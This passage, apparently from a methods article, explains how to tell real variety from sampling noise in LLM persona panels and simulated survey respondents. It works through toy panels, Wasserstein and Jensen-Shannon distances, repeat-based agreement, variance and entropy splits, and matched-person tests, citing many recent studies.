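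| Wasserstein distance | Just world | Gut feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Between human halves, average | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Between human halves, middle 95% of splits | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Between simulation and people, average | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Between simulation and people, middle 95% of simulations | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average simulation was clearly further from people than chance would explain, although some simulations were within the human range. The comparison slightly favors the simulations, because each human half had only 42 or 43 people, while each simulation had up to 85 simulated people and was compared with all 85 real ones. The Wasserstein distance expected from chance alone is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a perfect simulation would average about 0.035 and 0.02, rather than 0.05 and 0.03.

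A researcher choosing among 252 versions could also pick one that matched the human distribution by luck. Simulations that matched it well on one questionnaire did not reliably do so on the other (the correlation was 0.12, not statistically significant).

For a fair comparison, the developer can measure the distance from one half of the human raters to the other half, and then to a random sample of personas of the same size. Both distances then have the same noise floor. But if the halves are tiny, even a fair comparison may not reveal a homogeneous panel. For two pairs of raters from the 70/30 crowd, the total variation distance averages 0.33 and the divergence 0.24 bits. Between the clones and a pair of raters, the average distance is only 0.30 and the divergence 0.22 bits, so the clones would seem closer to people than people are to each other.

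### A near match on German parliamentary debates

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) used a split-half comparison with very few raters per item. Its judges, which had no personas, labelled passages from speeches as solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, mixed or none. A finer scheme divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four types each, for ten labels in total.

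For each passage with at least three human annotations, the researchers compared the annotators' label distribution with the votes of three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5 and gpt-oss-120B). They also tested single models, which put all their weight on one label, and a baseline that shuffled the models' predictions between passages. The human figures are averages over ten random splits of the annotators.

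| Compared with human annotators | Total variation, ten labels | Total variation, four labels | Divergence, ten labels | Divergence, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Three models together | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Single models | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Shuffled predictions | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

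With ten labels, the three models together were almost as close to the annotators as the annotators were to each other. Kostikova and colleagues concluded that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. The gap between the models and the shuffled baseline shows that the models' votes depended on the passage. But with four labels, the models diverged from the annotators nearly twice as much as the annotators diverged from each other, so the near match may reflect the ten-label scheme more than the models.

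The annotators came from a pool of four or five, so each half had between one and three votes per passage, far too few to estimate a distribution over ten labels. For two votes against two, the large-sample formula gives a meaningless floor of 1.1 nats, above the maximum possible divergence of 0.69. Much of the human-human distance of 0.45 is probably noise.

The rows also differed in the number of votes. In the toy crowd, two raters are on average 0.33 away from two others, but three raters are only 0.28 away from four others. The three models were compared with all the annotators at once, so even if they answered just as people do, their distance would be smaller than the one between the human halves. The real gap between models and people is therefore probably larger than it appears in the table.

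The same arithmetic partly explains why three models together did better than one, since combining votes lowers the distance even when the individual voters are no better. In the toy crowd, a single rater is on average 0.42 away from four others, while three raters together are 0.28 away.

### Are the models uncertain where people disagree?

An average distance also doesn't show whether a model's answers vary on the items that divide people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a second statistic, the rank correlation between human and model entropy across items, which works like the correlation of variances described earlier.

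The study used 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Four language models without personas labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The fifth model, RoBERTa, was smaller and had been fine-tuned, or further trained, on human labels from the same dataset.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people | Entropy correlation |
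|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 bits | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 bits | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 bits | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 bits | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 bits | 0.20 |

Among the four models that weren't fine-tuned, Qwen clearly had the lowest divergence, but its entropy correlation was hardly better than the others'. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low divergence to cautious answers. Qwen chose "neutral" 16 percentage points more often than people did, which avoided large errors without capturing how people disagreed.

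Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also lowered the divergence, from 0.64 to 0.57 bits for Llama and from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21, so its extra variation brought it closer to the human distributions but was no better matched to the items on which human raters disagreed more. None of these models had a persona, so all the variation in their answers was noise between repeats.

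The study doesn't include a distance between human raters, but with so few raters and 28 labels, the noise floor must be high. Noise in the human labels can't explain the whole gap, since RoBERTa reached 0.30 bits against the same raters. Noisy human entropies also weaken the entropy correlation, which needs more raters per item than a distance does. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), models trained on three annotators per text achieved 81% of the possible improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but about 30 percentage points less in entropy correlation. According to the paper, this is because the divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well.

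### Can a distance tell real variety from noise?

In the toy example, the stable and misassigned panels have a distance of exactly zero from people on every item. The noise panel, with 1,000 personas, has an average total variation distance of 0.012 and an average divergence of about 0.0002 bits. Both averages approach zero as the panel grows. A low distance is good evidence that the panel gives each label the right share, but it does not measure whether a persona would repeat its answer.

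In survey simulations, these distances depend little on individual personas. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared 5,441 simulated Americans with the same number of survey respondents on ten questions. They drew each persona's attributes independently, so no persona stood for a particular respondent. When they drew a new set of personas, the average divergence typically changed by only about 0.0008. They say they compare only the totals and don't claim that any persona predicts a real person's answer.

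*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models' simulated answers to a US social survey were closer to the real ones when the models were asked for a whole group's answers (divergences of 0.011 to 0.023) than when they gave one answer at a time (0.056 to 0.090). But their predictions for individual people were usually worse than simple statistical baselines, and at best as good.

In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) used Jensen-Shannon distance to test whether added variety was real. They simulated an experiment in which 929 people played attackers with two possible targets. Each participant read an announcement about new security measures, estimated the chances that the measures protected the first target, the second or both, and then decided which target to attack, if any.

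When given each participant's demographics, GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different combinations of estimates, while the real participants produced 340. Versions fine-tuned on some of the participants' answers produced between 244 and 374. To test whether this variation was meaningful or "merely introduces random noise", the researchers measured how far each model's estimates were from the human ones. The distance for every fine-tuned version was at most about half that of the original model, which the researchers took as evidence of better alignment.

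The result rules out that fine-tuning scattered the estimates evenly over all possible values, because they then wouldn't have matched the human distribution so well. But Jensen-Shannon distance can't show whether the new variety reflects differences between the participants. A model that ignored the participant's profile and drew a set of estimates at random from the human data would have had an even lower distance.

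Other results from the study suggest that much of the match may not depend on demographics. When Wang and colleagues left the demographics out of the fine-tuning data, the distances hardly changed, so the model could match the group without that information. They also reran the original experiment's regressions on the simulated data. The version with the most variety (374 combinations) recovered none of the 13 statistically significant effects with the correct sign, and the best version recovered ten.

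There is some evidence that the fine-tuned models' decisions were related to their estimates. Real participants attacked the target they thought most likely to be protected about 25% of the time. The original model almost always did so, but the two versions fine-tuned on all the experimental conditions did so about 24% of the time. Even so, the model might have invented a new, internally consistent attacker for each answer, regardless of the profile. Testing this would have required several responses for each participant, and there was only one.

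## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

The noise and stable toy panels score alike on spread of answers and distance from human answers, but asking each persona the same item twice can distinguish them. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 personas in each panel choose B on an item, and then all 1,000 answer it again. In the stable panel, the same 300 choose B the second time. In the noise panel, about 300 choose B the second time, but only about 90 of them also chose it the first time.

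Developers can use these repeats to compare agreement, variance or entropy. The three methods look different but rest on nearly the same calculation.

### Does a persona agree with itself more than with others?

The *repeat-based agreement gap* is the agreement between repeats of one persona minus the agreement between different personas. In the stable panel, repeats of one persona agree 100% of the time and different personas agree 58% of the time, so the gap is 0.42. In the noise panel, both figures are 58%, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for the clones, because different clones agree as often as repeats of one clone.

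The gap is easier to interpret as a fraction of all the disagreement between personas. If *R* is the agreement between repeats and *B* is the agreement between personas, this fraction is

(*R* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

This statistic has the same form as kappa, but with the agreement between personas in place of chance agreement. It equals 1 for the stable panel and 0 for the noise panel.

The same comparison works for any source of disagreement, including the choice of model. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who discussed 38 contested topics with a chatbot. A judge model then classified the chatbot's final position as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. The researchers ran 148 conversations twice with Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, and the verdicts matched in 117 of them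 (79.1%). When a different model played the same user, the verdict matched the Opus verdict 73.0% of the time on average.

Verdicts changed in 21% of the repeats, where the model stayed the same, so the 27% disagreement between simulators overstates the effect of the model. By the formula above, only about 23% of the disagreement comes from the choice of simulator, and even that is uncertain. With 148 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat agreement runs from about 72% to 85%, so the true gap between the two disagreement rates could be zero. Nogueira and colleagues repeated only the Opus conversations. If the other models are less consistent than Opus, noise would account for more of the disagreement.

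Preference judges can be just as inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times on only 61.3% of items. When three answers aren't all the same, at most one of the three possible pairs matches, so two runs agreed on average at most 0.613 + 0.387/3, or 74%, of the time. Two personas that had no effect on such a judge would therefore still disagree on at least 26% of items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports better consistency. At temperature 1, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed with each other 76% of the time.

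### Splitting the variance

The between-persona variance share, defined earlier, measures the same thing. Suppose A counts as 1 and B as 0, and persona *p* chooses A on an item with probability *q*ₚ. The between-persona variance is the variance of *q*ₚ across personas, and the within-persona noise variance is the average of *q*ₚ(1 − *q*ₚ). They add up to the variance of a single answer from a random persona, which is 0.21 on an item that splits 70/30.

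In the stable panel, *q*ₚ is 1 for 700 personas and 0 for the other 300, so all of the 0.21 variance comes from differences between personas. In the noise panel, *q*ₚ is 0.7 for every persona, so all of the variance is sampling noise.

Two repeats of persona *p* agree with probability 1 − 2*q*ₚ(1 − *q*ₚ). When this is averaged over personas, the agreement gap is exactly twice the between-persona variance, and (*R* − *B*) / (1 − *B*) is exactly the between-persona share of the variance. With three or more unordered labels, the result holds if the developer treats each label as a separate yes-or-no variable and sums the variances.

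For ratings on a scale, the usual model is

*Y* = *μ* + *u* + *ε*

where *μ* is the average rating for the item, *u* is the persona's stable difference from that average, and *ε* is noise that changes with each repeat. The share is then Var(*u*) / (Var(*u*) + Var(*ε*)). Statisticians call this the one-way *intraclass correlation*, or ICC(1), because it equals the correlation across personas between one repeat and another.

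Suchecki and Florès used this measure in their survey simulation. They took 1,000 of their personas and asked GPT-5-mini each of the 15 questions three times per persona, always in a new call with no memory of earlier answers. These are the results for four of the questions, with the variance expressed as a fraction of the variance among the matched people:

| Question | Repeats that matched exactly | Between-persona variance share | Total variance (people = 1) |
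|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to reduce climate change | 62% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Life satisfaction | 73% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Loyalty to leaders | 74% | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Interest in politics | 92% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 15 | 71% | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The question with the most exact matches between repeats has the lowest share. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of the personas, so most repeats matched, but they also matched the answers of other personas. On climate change, repeats matched less often, but the answers changed little between repeats compared with the differences between personas. A developer who reported only exact matches would have ranked these two questions in the wrong order.

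The share is also only useful alongside the total variance, because it doesn't show how large the stable differences are. Multiplying the two gives the stable variance. For interest in politics, this is only about 8% of the variance among people, so the personas are very similar to each other even though most of their variation isn't noise. The figure is 94% for loyalty to leaders and averages about 52% over all 15 questions. People's answers contain noise as well, so the stable differences between people are smaller than their total variance. A panel of nearly identical personas can have a share close to 1, and if the personas always give the same answer, the share is undefined because both variances are zero.

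Repeated sampling can't make up for the missing differences between people. The noise in GPT-5-mini's answers amounted to about 10% of the human variance, but the persona attributes could not predict 81% of that variance.

The share of noise depends heavily on the model. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had synthetic Korean personas answer a survey about digital services. About 190 of them answered it five times each, at temperature 1. Differences between personas accounted for 84% of the variance with Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 34% with EXAONE, a Korean model with downloadable weights, so about two thirds of EXAONE's variance was noise. The choice of model may not be the only cause, since Gemini could reason briefly before answering and EXAONE could not.

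This problem did not show up in the panel's totals. When Kim and Cho ran the full EXAONE panel of about 8,000 personas three times, its average error against the real survey was between 13.7 and 13.8 percentage points on every run. Gemini's error was 17.0 points. A developer who chose the model with totals closer to the human ones would therefore have picked EXAONE, even though its personas were far less consistent than Gemini's.

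### Splitting the entropy

Entropy gives a third version of the split, which suits labels that have no order. The developer calculates the entropy of all the personas' answers pooled together, then subtracts the average entropy of each persona's own answers:

*I* = *H*(pooled answers) − average of *H*(answers of one persona)

The result is the *mutual information* between persona and answer, which measures how much knowing the persona helps predict the answer. It is also a Jensen-Shannon divergence, extended from two distributions to the whole panel, so it can be read as the distance between the personas rather than between the panel and people.

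On an item that splits 70/30, the pooled answers of the stable panel have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Each persona always repeats its answer, so its own entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 bits. In the noise panel, the pooled answers and each persona's own answers both have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

| On one item | Clones | Noise | Stable | Misassigned |
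|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeats | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between personas | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Between-persona variance | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Within-persona noise variance | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Between-persona variance share | Undefined | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

Real panels fall in between. Suppose half of the personas choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The pooled split is again 70/30. Repeats agree 66% of the time and different personas 58% of the time, so the variance share is 0.08/0.42, or 19%. The mutual information is 0.15 bits, which is 17% of the pooled entropy. The two percentages differ slightly because variance and entropy weigh uneven splits differently, but by either measure more than 80% of the disagreement is noise.

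### The trap of using only a few repeats

Averaging a persona's repeated answers removes only part of the noise. If each persona answers *r* times, the variance of the persona averages is the between-persona variance plus 1/*r* of the noise variance. A developer who treats the variance of these averages as the between-persona variance will find differences even when the personas do not differ.

With two repeats, the averages in the noise panel have a variance of 0.21/2, or 0.105, which is half of the total variance. The between-persona share therefore appears to be 0.5 although its true value is zero. In general, if the true share is *s*, the naive estimate is about

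*s* + (1 − *s*)/*r*

Mutual information has the same problem. Two answers from a persona in the noise panel match 58% of the time, which gives an estimated entropy of zero, and differ 42% of the time, which gives 1 bit. The estimate averages 0.42 bits, but the true entropy is 0.88 bits, and the missing 0.46 bits are wrongly counted as information about the persona.

| Repeats per persona | Apparent variance share in the noise panel | Apparent mutual information |
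|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.88 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.46 bits |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.17 bits |
| Very many | 0 | 0 bits |

Adding more personas doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from having too few answers per persona. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) averages each simulated person's answers over the steps of a simulation, then measures disagreement as the standard deviation of those averages, without correcting for noise. Longer simulations would therefore tend to show less disagreement, even if the simulated people differed just as much.

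The remedy for the variance share is to use the covariance between separate repeats. In the model above, a persona's first answer is *μ* + *u* + *ε*₁ and its second is *μ* + *u* + *ε*₂. The noise terms are independent, so they contribute nothing to the covariance across personas, which is

Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂) = Var(*u*)

In the noise panel, 49% of personas choose A both times. Subtracting the product of the shares choosing A each time, 0.7 × 0.7, gives a covariance of 0. In the stable panel, 70% choose A both times, so the covariance is 0.70 − 0.49, or 0.21. Dividing each covariance by the variance of a single answer, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, gives the correct shares of variance due to stable differences between personas, 0 and 1.

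With more than two repeats, the developer can average the covariance over every pair of repeats. The developer can get the same answer by taking the variance of the persona averages and subtracting the estimated noise variance divided by the number of repeats, *r*. Priest used this kind of subtraction to estimate how much writing style affected remedies for consumer complaints. The corrected estimate will be slightly negative on some items by chance. The developer should keep these negative values when averaging over items, because replacing them with zeros would bring back some of the upward bias.

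The agreement gap needs no correction, because it never compares an answer with itself. Mutual information is harder to correct. With two repeats, the Miller–Madow correction only lowers the false 0.46 bits in the noise panel to about 0.10 bits. The developer can also shuffle the answers on an item between personas many times and recalculate the mutual information each time. If the original value is no higher than the shuffled ones, the panel shows no sign of stable differences. But the developer shouldn't just subtract the shuffled average from the original value, because in the stable panel with two repeats, that would cut the correct 0.88 bits roughly in half.

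All of these methods assume that two repeats share only the persona. The order of the responses can violate this assumption. Suppose a judge always chooses the first response, and the developer draws a random order once for each persona and keeps it for every repeat. Every persona will then agree with itself 100% of the time and with others 50% of the time, so the between-persona share will be 1 even though the personas have no effect. Showing all personas the same order removes this false variation, while drawing a new order for every repeat makes the position bias count as noise.

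### Reading probabilities instead of asking again

Some models let the developer see the probability of each possible next token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. If the judge has to answer with a single letter, the probabilities of "A" and "B" give *q*ₚ directly. One call is then as precise as a very large number of repeats, and there is no small-sample bias to correct. In the noise panel, the developer would see a probability of 0.7 for every persona and know that the personas don't differ.

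Bang and colleagues used this method for Qwen and Gemma models. The numbered answer options received 99.7% of the probability on average, so ignoring other tokens lost almost nothing. If a judge often started its answer with a different word, the probabilities of the options alone could be misleading.

The method doesn't work as simply for a judge that reasons before answering. The reasoning may nearly determine the verdict before the model gives it, which pushes the final probabilities close to 0 or 1, even though another run could reach the opposite verdict. The developer then needs to repeat complete runs, including the reasoning. Repeated runs are also needed for models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

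### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, so repeats should be nearly identical. Suchecki and Florès therefore expected little variation from their Gemini model, which they ran at temperature zero, and left it out of their repeat test. They note, however, that a hosted service can still return different answers because of how it runs the model or because it updates the model.

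In the noise panel, every persona has the same 0.7 probability of choosing the majority answer, so any two personas disagree 42% of the time when their answers are sampled. At temperature zero, every persona chooses the majority answer and the disagreement disappears, because removing the randomness doesn't give the personas different preferences.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate tiny differences. Suppose half of the personas choose A with probability 0.51 and the other half with probability 0.49. At temperature 1, the between-persona share of the variance is 0.0004, and the rest is sampling noise. At temperature zero, the first half always chooses A, the second half always chooses B, and the share is 1. This split is repeatable, but it comes from a difference of two percentage points, which a small change in the wording of the personas might reverse.

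High repeat agreement at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the personas are distinct. Shen and colleagues also found that a repeatable preference can reverse when the persona is paraphrased. A developer who plans to use a panel at temperature zero can still find out how decisive the personas are by measuring the panel's noise at temperature 1 or reading the token probabilities.

### When remedies for uniformity only add noise

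The most thorough study of noise in simulated panels is the test of common remedies for uniformity by Bang and colleagues, mentioned earlier. It simulated three US political surveys:

- 622 online workers who answered 14 questions on five policy areas, most of them again ten days later
- 856 respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, with 12 questions, and an older panel that had answered again after two years
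- 1,284 people who rated federal spending in five areas, most of whom took part in a follow-up

The basic personas listed each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B answered all three surveys, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered only the first.

The simulated public was too predictable. Its opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the personas' answers as in real people's. The personas mostly followed the party line, while real partisans often break with their party on particular issues.

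Noise can hide this problem, because it weakens correlations. If two questions have between-persona variance shares of *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the personas' stable opinions on them have a correlation of *ρ*, the correlation between single answers is

*ρ*√(*s*₁*s*₂)

Halving both shares halves the correlation, even if the personas' opinions are as stereotyped as before.

Bang and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variance between personas, averaged it over the questions, and divided it by the correlation between real people's first and second answers. A value of 1 means that the personas were as consistent as people. These are some of the results for Qwen on the ten-day survey, after the researchers adjusted every panel's answers to match the human distribution within each party. The last column shows what the formula predicts if the remedy changed only the noise.

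| Persona | Reliability (people = 1) | Correlation between unrelated issues (people = 1) | Correlation predicted from added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic profile | 0.52 | 1.21 | |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.44 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Invented life story | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The predictions are close to the actual correlations, so added noise can explain nearly all of the apparent improvement. With the diversity instruction and the life story, the correlations look almost the same as those among real people. But the Qwen personas under the various remedies switched sides on an issue in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when asked twice, compared with 8.1% for real people after ten days.

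To check whether any of the variety was real rather than noise, the researchers *sharpened* the answers, making each persona's likely answers even more likely, as lowering the temperature would. Once the answers were about as reliable as human ones, the correlations between unrelated issues rose to 1.66 times the human level for the basic profile, 1.59 times with the diversity instruction and 1.65 times with the life story, so hardly any of the improvement was left.

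The result is less clear for Gemma, whose personas were already about as consistent as people. The diversity instruction lowered the correlations from 2.03 to 1.72 times the human level while reducing reliability only from 0.98 to 0.90. After sharpening, the correlation was still 1.73 times the human level, so the instruction changed the personas' stable opinions but left them far more correlated than people's. With GPT-6.1-Sol, every type of persona was at least as consistent as people. Noise therefore doesn't explain the effect of every remedy on every model, and only repeats or token probabilities can show when it does.

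### Comparing panels at the same reliability

The researchers' own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, is meant to add stable differences instead of noise. Each persona receives a random level of interest in politics, random priorities among six values, and random departures from its party's line on named issues. For example, a persona might be "somewhat more conservative" on climate than others with the same general politics. Personas with less interest in politics depart from the line more often. Sharpening then makes each persona's answers more consistent. When there are two options, it raises the probability of an answer from 70% to more than 99%.

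Bang and colleagues tested the method by comparing the correlations between all pairs of questions in the simulated and human data. They measured error as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of correlations. Adding random answers to an overly predictable simulated public can lower this error, so they compared the methods at the same reliability, 0.9 of the human level. The last column shows the error between two samples of real people.

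| Survey | Qwen, new method | Qwen, best alternative | Gemma, new method | Gemma, best alternative | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six comparisons, although its small advantage for Gemma on federal spending could be due to chance. Without matching, the life-story personas on Qwen would have seemed better on the ten-day survey, because their error with their original noise was 1.46, compared with 1.68 for the new method.

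Two controls support the idea that stable departures from the party line are what matters. Replacing the added traits with hobbies and daily routines raised the error on Qwen from 1.68 to 2.10, so a longer profile alone wasn't enough. Keeping the traits but removing the sharpening lowered the error to 1.50, though reliability also dropped from 0.95 to 0.54. The personas also kept most of their consistency when the researchers reworded the questions.

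The study also shows that matching the human label distribution can create noise. In 16 of 36 cases, after the researchers adjusted an alternative method's answers to the human distribution, no amount of sharpening could bring the method to 0.9 of human reliability. If all the personas in a party prefer the same answer but only 70% of the party's real members do, an adjustment that treats these personas alike can reach 70% only by making each of them choose that answer at random 70% of the time. The disagreement this creates among the personas is noise.

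The comparison has several limits. The researchers tried 32 versions of their own personas on part of the ten-day survey, while most of the alternatives used fixed text, although the chosen version also did well on the other two surveys. With GPT-6.1-Sol, which didn't provide token probabilities for sharpening, the new method had a higher error than the diversity instruction (2.22 against 1.91) when the adjustment used each party's human answers, but a lower error (2.47 against 3.91) when it used only the overall human answers. The developer also has to name every issue in advance, because a departure on one issue didn't carry over to others. For preference judging, the developer would need to know which qualities of a response people disagree about.

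Because the added traits are random, the developer can't use them to learn what any particular person thinks. At best, the method produces something like the misassigned toy panel, with realistic and stable differences that belong to the wrong people. Bang and colleagues say they aim to reproduce a population, not its individual members.

### Extreme personas look more stable

Personas sometimes account for nearly all of the variance. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, each worded three ways, and added a condition with no persona. In 50 independent runs per condition, each model wrote about a workday and filled in a 12-question ADHD scale as the persona. Three language models that weren't told the assigned persona also rated the accounts.

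The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% of the variance in the ratings. Differences between runs that the assigned condition, model and wording couldn't explain made up about 7% of each. These are the questionnaire scores, on a scale from 0 to 36:

| Persona | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low ADHD | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| None | 14.7 | 4.5 |
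| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| High ADHD | 29.0 | 2.6 |

Persona explains such a high share of the variance partly because the researchers chose personas that were far apart. Between-persona variance grows with the square of the distance between the personas' averages. Persona would have explained about 71% of the variance if the study had compared only the moderate and high personas, and about 17% if it had compared only the moderate persona with no persona. These figures are rough because the standard deviations also include differences between models and wordings, but they come from the same models answering the same questions.

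Extreme personas also reduce the noise. A persona with almost no symptoms scores close to zero, so its score has little room to vary, while a moderate persona can plausibly give several answers to each question. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that extreme descriptions give the model clearer guidance. The questionnaire asked about the symptoms described in the profiles, so each profile nearly contained the answers.

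Preference judges could produce equally high figures if their personas have opposite tastes, like the beginner and the advanced developer in the study by Itzhak and colleagues. A panel sampled from a real population contains mostly moderate people, so its between-persona variance share could be far lower on the same model. The panel's developer therefore has to measure that share with the personas and items the panel will use.

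## Do the simulated differences match those between real people?

A persona can give the same answers every time and still misrepresent the person it is based on. For example, the between-persona variance share is 1 in both the stable and the misassigned toy panels, which differ only in whose answers each persona gives. *Matched-person tests* check for such errors by comparing each persona's answers with those of the real person whose profile it received.

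Most evidence from such tests comes from surveys, where the same people have often answered many questions. A few studies have also compared simulated differences with real ones in preference judging.

### Separating the person from the item

The simplest matched-person score is how often a persona and its real counterpart agree. This score can be high even if the judge ignores the profile. When 95% of people prefer response A, a judge that always picks A will match 95% of them. In the toy example, the clones match 70% of people and the misassigned personas only 58%, although neither panel captures anything about individuals. The 73% agreement that Dong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on PRISM may also come partly from many items on which most people would have made the same choice.

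The *within-item correlation* avoids this problem. For each item, the developer correlates people's answers with their personas' answers, then averages the correlations over items. Favoring the more popular response can't raise this correlation, because that response is the same for everyone who judges the item. The correlation is 1 for the stable panel and about 0 for the noise and misassigned panels. It is undefined for the clones, because they all give the same answer to any one item.

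*De-meaned R²* pools the items instead. If *z*(*p*, *i*) is person *p*'s answer to item *i*, *ẑ*(*p*, *i*) is the persona's answer, and *m*(*i*) is the average human answer to the item, it equals

Corr²(*z*(*p*, *i*) − *m*(*i*), *ẑ*(*p*, *i*) − *m*(*i*))

calculated over all combinations of person and item. It is 1 for the stable panel and 0 for the clones. Squaring hides the direction of the correlation, so a panel that reversed everyone's tastes could also score 1. So could a panel whose differences were in the right direction but a tenth of the right size. The developer therefore has to check the sign of the correlation and the spread of the answers as well.

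As a control for either score, the developer shuffles the answers, giving each persona's complete set to a different person chosen at random, and recalculates the score. The label distribution on every item stays the same, so any part of the score that remains after shuffling is unrelated to individuals. Shuffling the stable panel this way produces the misassigned panel.

### The ceiling set by people's own inconsistency

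Even a perfect persona can't predict the noise in a person's answers. Suppose a share *r* of the variance around the item means is stable and the rest is noise. If the same people answer twice, *r* is also the correlation between their two sets of answers after subtracting the item means.

A persona that reproduced the stable part exactly would have a de-meaned R² of *r*, the highest possible score. A person's own earlier answers would score only *r*², because they contain noise too. A persona could therefore, in principle, predict people better than their own earlier answers do. For example, if people pick their favored response 80% of the time, a persona that always picks it will match 80% of their verdicts, while their own earlier verdicts will match only 68%.

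Noise in the persona's answers lowers the limit further. With one answer per item, the limit is *r* times the between-persona variance share. For *r* = 0.61 and EXAONE's share of 0.34 in the survey by Kim and Cho, it would be 0.21. Averaging each persona's repeated answers before comparing them with the person's removes most of this reduction.

### An average answer beats the personas

Ahn and colleagues applied these tests to four public datasets of survey answers and experiments:

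- **Twin-2K-500**, in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice
- **the Megastudy**, a set of new studies with participants from the same pool
- **ANES**, an American election survey
- **SocSci210**, a collection of 210 social science experiments

For each dataset, they scored the simulated people that earlier researchers had built. They compared their scores with those of a baseline that predicts the other participants' average answer to the same question, using no information about the person.

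| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy (0 to 100) | Accuracy of the average answer | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the model in every dataset. The comparison slightly favors the average, because the models were not given other people's answers to the question. But it shows that an accuracy of 75 out of 100 is no evidence that a persona resembles its real counterpart. The models were much better at predicting which questions would get high answers. In the Megastudy, their average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the human average.

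The models captured little about individuals, but what they did capture was not due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the Megastudy predictions between participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing.

The choice of score can reverse a study's conclusion. The team that built the Twin-2K-500 personas found that they did well when their accuracy was compared with how accurately people reproduced their own earlier answers. A second team used the same personas to predict answers in new studies, calculated a correlation within each item, and found that the predictions distinguished poorly between people. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first team's test and found that the personas were 89% as accurate as people's own earlier answers, while predicting the average answer for everyone was 93% as accurate.

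Few studies would have detected this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using simulated people. By their criteria, 35 checked only averages or group results, 11 also checked distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six used the average answer as a baseline.

### The missing part is mostly stable

Low scores would matter less if people's departures from the average were mainly noise. Twin-2K-500 can test this because its participants answered 49 of the questions again about four weeks later. Ahn and colleagues split the answers into four parts:

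answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

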